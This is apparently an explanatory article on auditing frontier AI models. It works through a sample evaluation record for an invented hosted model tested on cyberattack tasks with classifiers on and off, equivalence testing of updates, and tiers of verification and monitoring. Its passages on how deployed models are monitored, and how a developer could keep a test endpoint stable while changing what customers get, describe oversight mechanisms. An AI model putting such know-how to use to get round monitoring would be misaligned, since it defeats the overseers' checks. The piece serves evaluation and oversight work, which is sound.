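The costs are rough estimates, and they cover auditing much more than a model's identity. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the top two levels might be ready in 2027 if large investments began soon.

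Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around a fixed checkpoint that make an audit out of date, such as a looser filter or different routing at certain times of day. They propose that every certificate list the conditions it depends on, including the model version, the safety configuration and how the model reaches users. It should also define which changes require a new evaluation, though they acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large such a change must be.

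### A record for an invented model

Suppose a developer sells access to a hosted model called Heron 2, and a regulator wants to know how well it can carry out cyberattacks. The regulator will require stronger protections if the model solves 60% of a set of 200 tasks. An outside tester runs the tasks with the developer's classifiers off (test A) and on (test B), and issues this record:

| Field | Entry | Basis |
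|---|---|---|
| Item | Snapshot heron-2-2026-05-18 at the developer's European endpoint | Model name returned with every answer |
| Weight digest | One digest for the original file, one for the 8-bit file on the servers | Developer's calculation, with the tester watching |
| Serving stack | One type of GPU, a named engine and version, no batch invariance | Developer's statement |
| System prompt | The tester's 340 words, printed in full, with no hidden prompt | Tester's file and developer's statement |
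| Safeguards | Cyber classifier version 14, no fallback to another model, refusals scored as failures | Developer's statement and refusals in the logs |
| Harness | *Inspect* with its version and code commit, a command line, 100 messages per task, 180 seconds per command | Tester's files |
| Settings | Temperature 1, effort "high", at most 64,000 tokens per answer, no seed | Values the tester sent |
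| Dates | Access from June 1, 2026, runs on June 2 to 8, report on June 22 | Tester's logs |
| Runs | Ten runs of 200 tasks in each test, with all 4,000 attempts counted | Tester's logs |
| Tester's access | One week, API only, hidden reasoning visible, no weights | Contract |
| Result | Test A: 50% ± 1.5 points. Test B: 12% ± 1.4 points | Tester's calculation |
| Permitted changes | New serving stack or agreed kinds of post-training, if a retest shows a difference below 3 points. For test A, any classifier change | Agreement before the test |
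| Lapses | On any other change to the weights, an unexplained monitoring alarm, a much better harness, or December 22, 2026. For test B, on any classifier change | Agreement before the test |

The results relate only to the configurations in the record.

The "Basis" column is there so that readers don't give every entry equal weight. The tester knows the temperature they sent, but has only the developer's word for the type of GPU. The evidence for the digests falls between these two, because the tester saw the developer calculate them but didn't see the servers load those files to answer the test questions.

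Entries should be specific enough to still be clear after later changes. "Default effort" would have been a poor description of a test in Claude Code in spring 2026, because Anthropic changed the default twice. Readers could have learned a good deal from the harness's version number, because version 2.1.101 fixed the bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning, and Anthropic had resolved all three problems by version 2.1.116.

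The test needs a version number too. The International Network recommends a format such as 1.0.0, in which the first part changes after a significant redesign, the second after additions or adjustments and the third after bug fixes. It also advises testers to tune their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another, which should typically be 20% to 30% of the total. Heron's 200 tasks might therefore come from a pool of 800, with nearly all the rest used for tuning. If the tester had adjusted the harness on the same 200 tasks, the 50% result could be higher than the model would achieve on new ones.

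US AISI and UK AISI recorded many of these details in their 2024 test of o1. They gave the model 100 messages per attempt at each hacking challenge and stopped any command after 180 seconds. They reported using a temperature of 1 because it had worked best in simple trials. But they gave no identifier for o1 itself, so the record doesn't show exactly which model they tested.

The record should state what access the tester had, because failing to find something is weaker evidence of its absence when access was limited. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. The EU's code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. With a month and permission to fine-tune Heron 2, the tester might have raised its score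 well above 50%.

When a result lapses, the old measurement remains true of the configuration that the tester used in June, but the regulator can't keep treating it as a fact about the deployed model. If the developer strengthens the classifier in July after someone finds a jailbreak, test B lapses and someone has to repeat it, but test A still stands because the tester ran it with the classifiers off. If a much better harness appears in August, test A lapses even though the developer has changed nothing, because an attacker could now get more out of the same weights.

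### Showing that two versions perform the same

In September, the developer gives Heron 2 a little more post-training of a kind the record permits. The old version scores 50% on test A and the new one scores 51%. For the June result to still apply, the tester has to show that the true difference is smaller than the 3-point equivalence margin.

An ordinary significance test can't show this, because it assumes the versions are equal and looks for evidence that they aren't. Suppose the chance of passing is 50% on half of Heron 2's tasks, as in the earlier 200-task example. If the tester ran each version once, the test would miss a real difference of five points about 70% of the time, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that the versions are equal.

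Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. The tester assumes that the versions differ by at least the margin and has to produce evidence that they don't. The usual method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference:

d ± 1.645 × s

Here d is the observed difference and s is its standard deviation. The versions pass if the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. A 90% interval leaves a 5% risk at each end. Since the true difference can't be above +3 and below −3 at once, versions that really differ by 3 points or more pass at most 5% of the time.

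Suppose the observed difference is one point. With one run per version, s is about 3.5 points and the interval runs from −4.8 to 6.8. The new version could be much better or much worse, so the test is inconclusive. With ten runs per version and the same observed difference, s falls to about 1.1 points and the interval narrows to −0.8 to 2.8, so the versions pass.

Ten runs are still rather few, because even identical versions would fail fairly often:

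| Runs per version | 90% interval if the observed difference is 1 point | Chance that identical versions pass | Chance that versions 1 point apart pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.8 to 6.8 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | −1.6 to 3.6 | 20% | 16% |
| 10 | −0.8 to 2.8 | 70% | 53% |
| 15 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 90% | 70% |
| 25 | −0.2 to 2.2 | 99% | 88% |

A developer who is confident in an update would be sensible to pay for 15 or 25 runs. The tester must set the number in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the versions pass will approve too many bad updates. They should set the margin in advance too. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the metrics and the criteria for success before anyone knows the results, for much the same reason.

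For Heron 2, a 3-point margin is defensible because the model's 50% score is well below the regulator's 60% threshold. Adding 1.5 points for chance and 3 for permitted changes gives 54.5%, which leaves 5.5 points for gains from better elicitation. If the model had scored 57%, the same margin would have been far too wide. A regulator who cares only about increases in hacking skill can also ignore the lower end of the interval and check that the upper end is below 3 points.

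These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. The tester should alternate between the two versions over several days, so that a busy hour or a faulty server doesn't affect only one of them.

An unchanged total can also hide a gain on one kind of task and a loss on another. Separate margins for each kind would help, but they require much more data. For a group of 40 tasks with the same mix of stable and unstable ones, the allowance for chance after ten runs of each version is 4.1 points, so the group couldn't pass a 3-point margin even if the two versions scored the same.

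### Three levels of control

The record for Heron 2 relies on the developer's honesty in several places. How much that matters depends on what the regulator wants to claim. Stronger claims need stronger controls:

| Control | Main costs | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot and full disclosure | Staff time and keeping the snapshot available | "The model we were given in June solved about half of these tasks" |
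| Stable test endpoint, outside monitoring and a change log | Spare servers, regular retests and staff to investigate alarms | "Customers probably still get a model that performs about the same on this test" |
| Attested identity and retained weights | Special hardware, slower answers, secure storage and specialist auditors | "The tested weights and listed software produced this answer" |

The first level requires little extra work because providers already offer snapshots and harnesses already log most of the tester's fields. The developer would mainly have to disclose its side of the configuration. But a result at this level describes only the system that answered the tester at the time. To apply it to the system customers use today, the regulator has to trust the developer's promise that the snapshot hasn't changed.

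When a model is tested before release, the tested checkpoint may differ from the released model. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies submit a checkpoint through an API at least a week before launch, but calls verifying whether it matches the released model "a nontrivial problem".

At the second level, the developer keeps the tested configuration running at a separate endpoint. This gives outside monitors a reference they normally lack for a closed model. They can send the same prompts to the test endpoint and through ordinary customer accounts, then compare the responses. They need to check both because a developer could keep the test endpoint stable while changing what customers get.

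Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly monitoring can cost less than $150 a year. Investigating an alarm costs far more. If each attempt at one of Heron's tasks costs $2, running both versions 15 times costs $12,000. A change log saves some of that money because the tester knows what to look for. Standard methods are still lacking. NIST (2026) held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI systems and reports repeated calls for more guidance.

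The claim in the table includes "probably" because monitoring can miss some changes. It is still a much stronger claim about the deployed model than the first level allows.

The third level is for cases where the developer has a strong reason to cheat or where a mistake would have serious consequences. Attestation isn't ready for every large service. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by the nonprofit OpenMined with Anthropic and UK AISI, which used secure areas on Nvidia's H100 chips but only with small systems that weren't in production. Until attestation works at scale, replaying a sample of answers on the developer's premises is a reasonable substitute.

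Retaining the weights is useful even without attestation. An equivalence test needs fresh runs of both versions with the same harness and grader, so it can't be done if the developer has deleted the old version. Researchers can also run new tests on old models if the weights are retained. If someone invents a better test for flattery next year, they could use it to find out whether an update made the model worse or whether the model always had the problem.

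Storing a model's weights is cheap. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which would cost about $500 a year at a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Guarding the weights against theft costs more, and so does running the model, though a tester would need the servers for only a few days at a time. The developer must also keep the chat template, tokenizer, serving software and old classifiers, because weights run without the right software can give very misleading results, as Kimi K2's failed tool calls showed. The developer should keep everything for at least as long as anyone relies on the test result.

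### Cost, secrecy and false precision

The International Network accepts that evaluators with few resources have to prioritise, and says it is an open question which items they should put first. They could reasonably start with everything the harness can log automatically, plus the model identifier, the dates and the state of the safeguards, since these take very little effort to record. A tester who can pay for only two runs can still publish a useful result with a wide interval, but shouldn't claim that an update has left the model unchanged.

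Cost is a weaker objection for the most capable models. The $12,000 retest would be at most 4% of the estimated price of even an AAL-1 audit. Testing agents that work for hours could cost far more per attempt, but a regulator can reserve the larger tests for important decisions.

Publishing a description of the classifiers could help attackers, and publishing the system prompt or details of how the developer serves its models could help competitors. The public record can instead give a digest of each secret entry, while the regulator holds the full text. If the system prompt is short, the developer should add a long random number before calculating the digest, so that outsiders can't identify the prompt by guessing likely ones and comparing digests.

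Companies already share secrets under similar arrangements. Brundage and colleagues note that in mergers, "clean teams" examine confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. They recommend that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. If the safeguards field for Heron 2 were blank, the regulator could rely on test A but not on test B.

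The tester also has information to protect, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators' privacy especially badly. The contract should forbid the developer from keeping the 200 tasks or training on them. The tester could also hold some tasks back for the retest, but would then have to run both versions on those tasks.

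A detailed record can also make a rough score look exact, because the score appears beside a digest that identifies a file down to the last bit. For Heron 2, the ± 1.5 points in the record covers only the noise from repeating the same 200 tasks. The range for how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind is about ± 5 points, and more runs would barely narrow it. Neither range covers the choice of harness. US AISI and UK AISI noted that their error bars for o1 did not reflect how much the results might change with a different agent design. The tester should print both ranges, explain what each one covers, and leave out decimal places that the test can't support.
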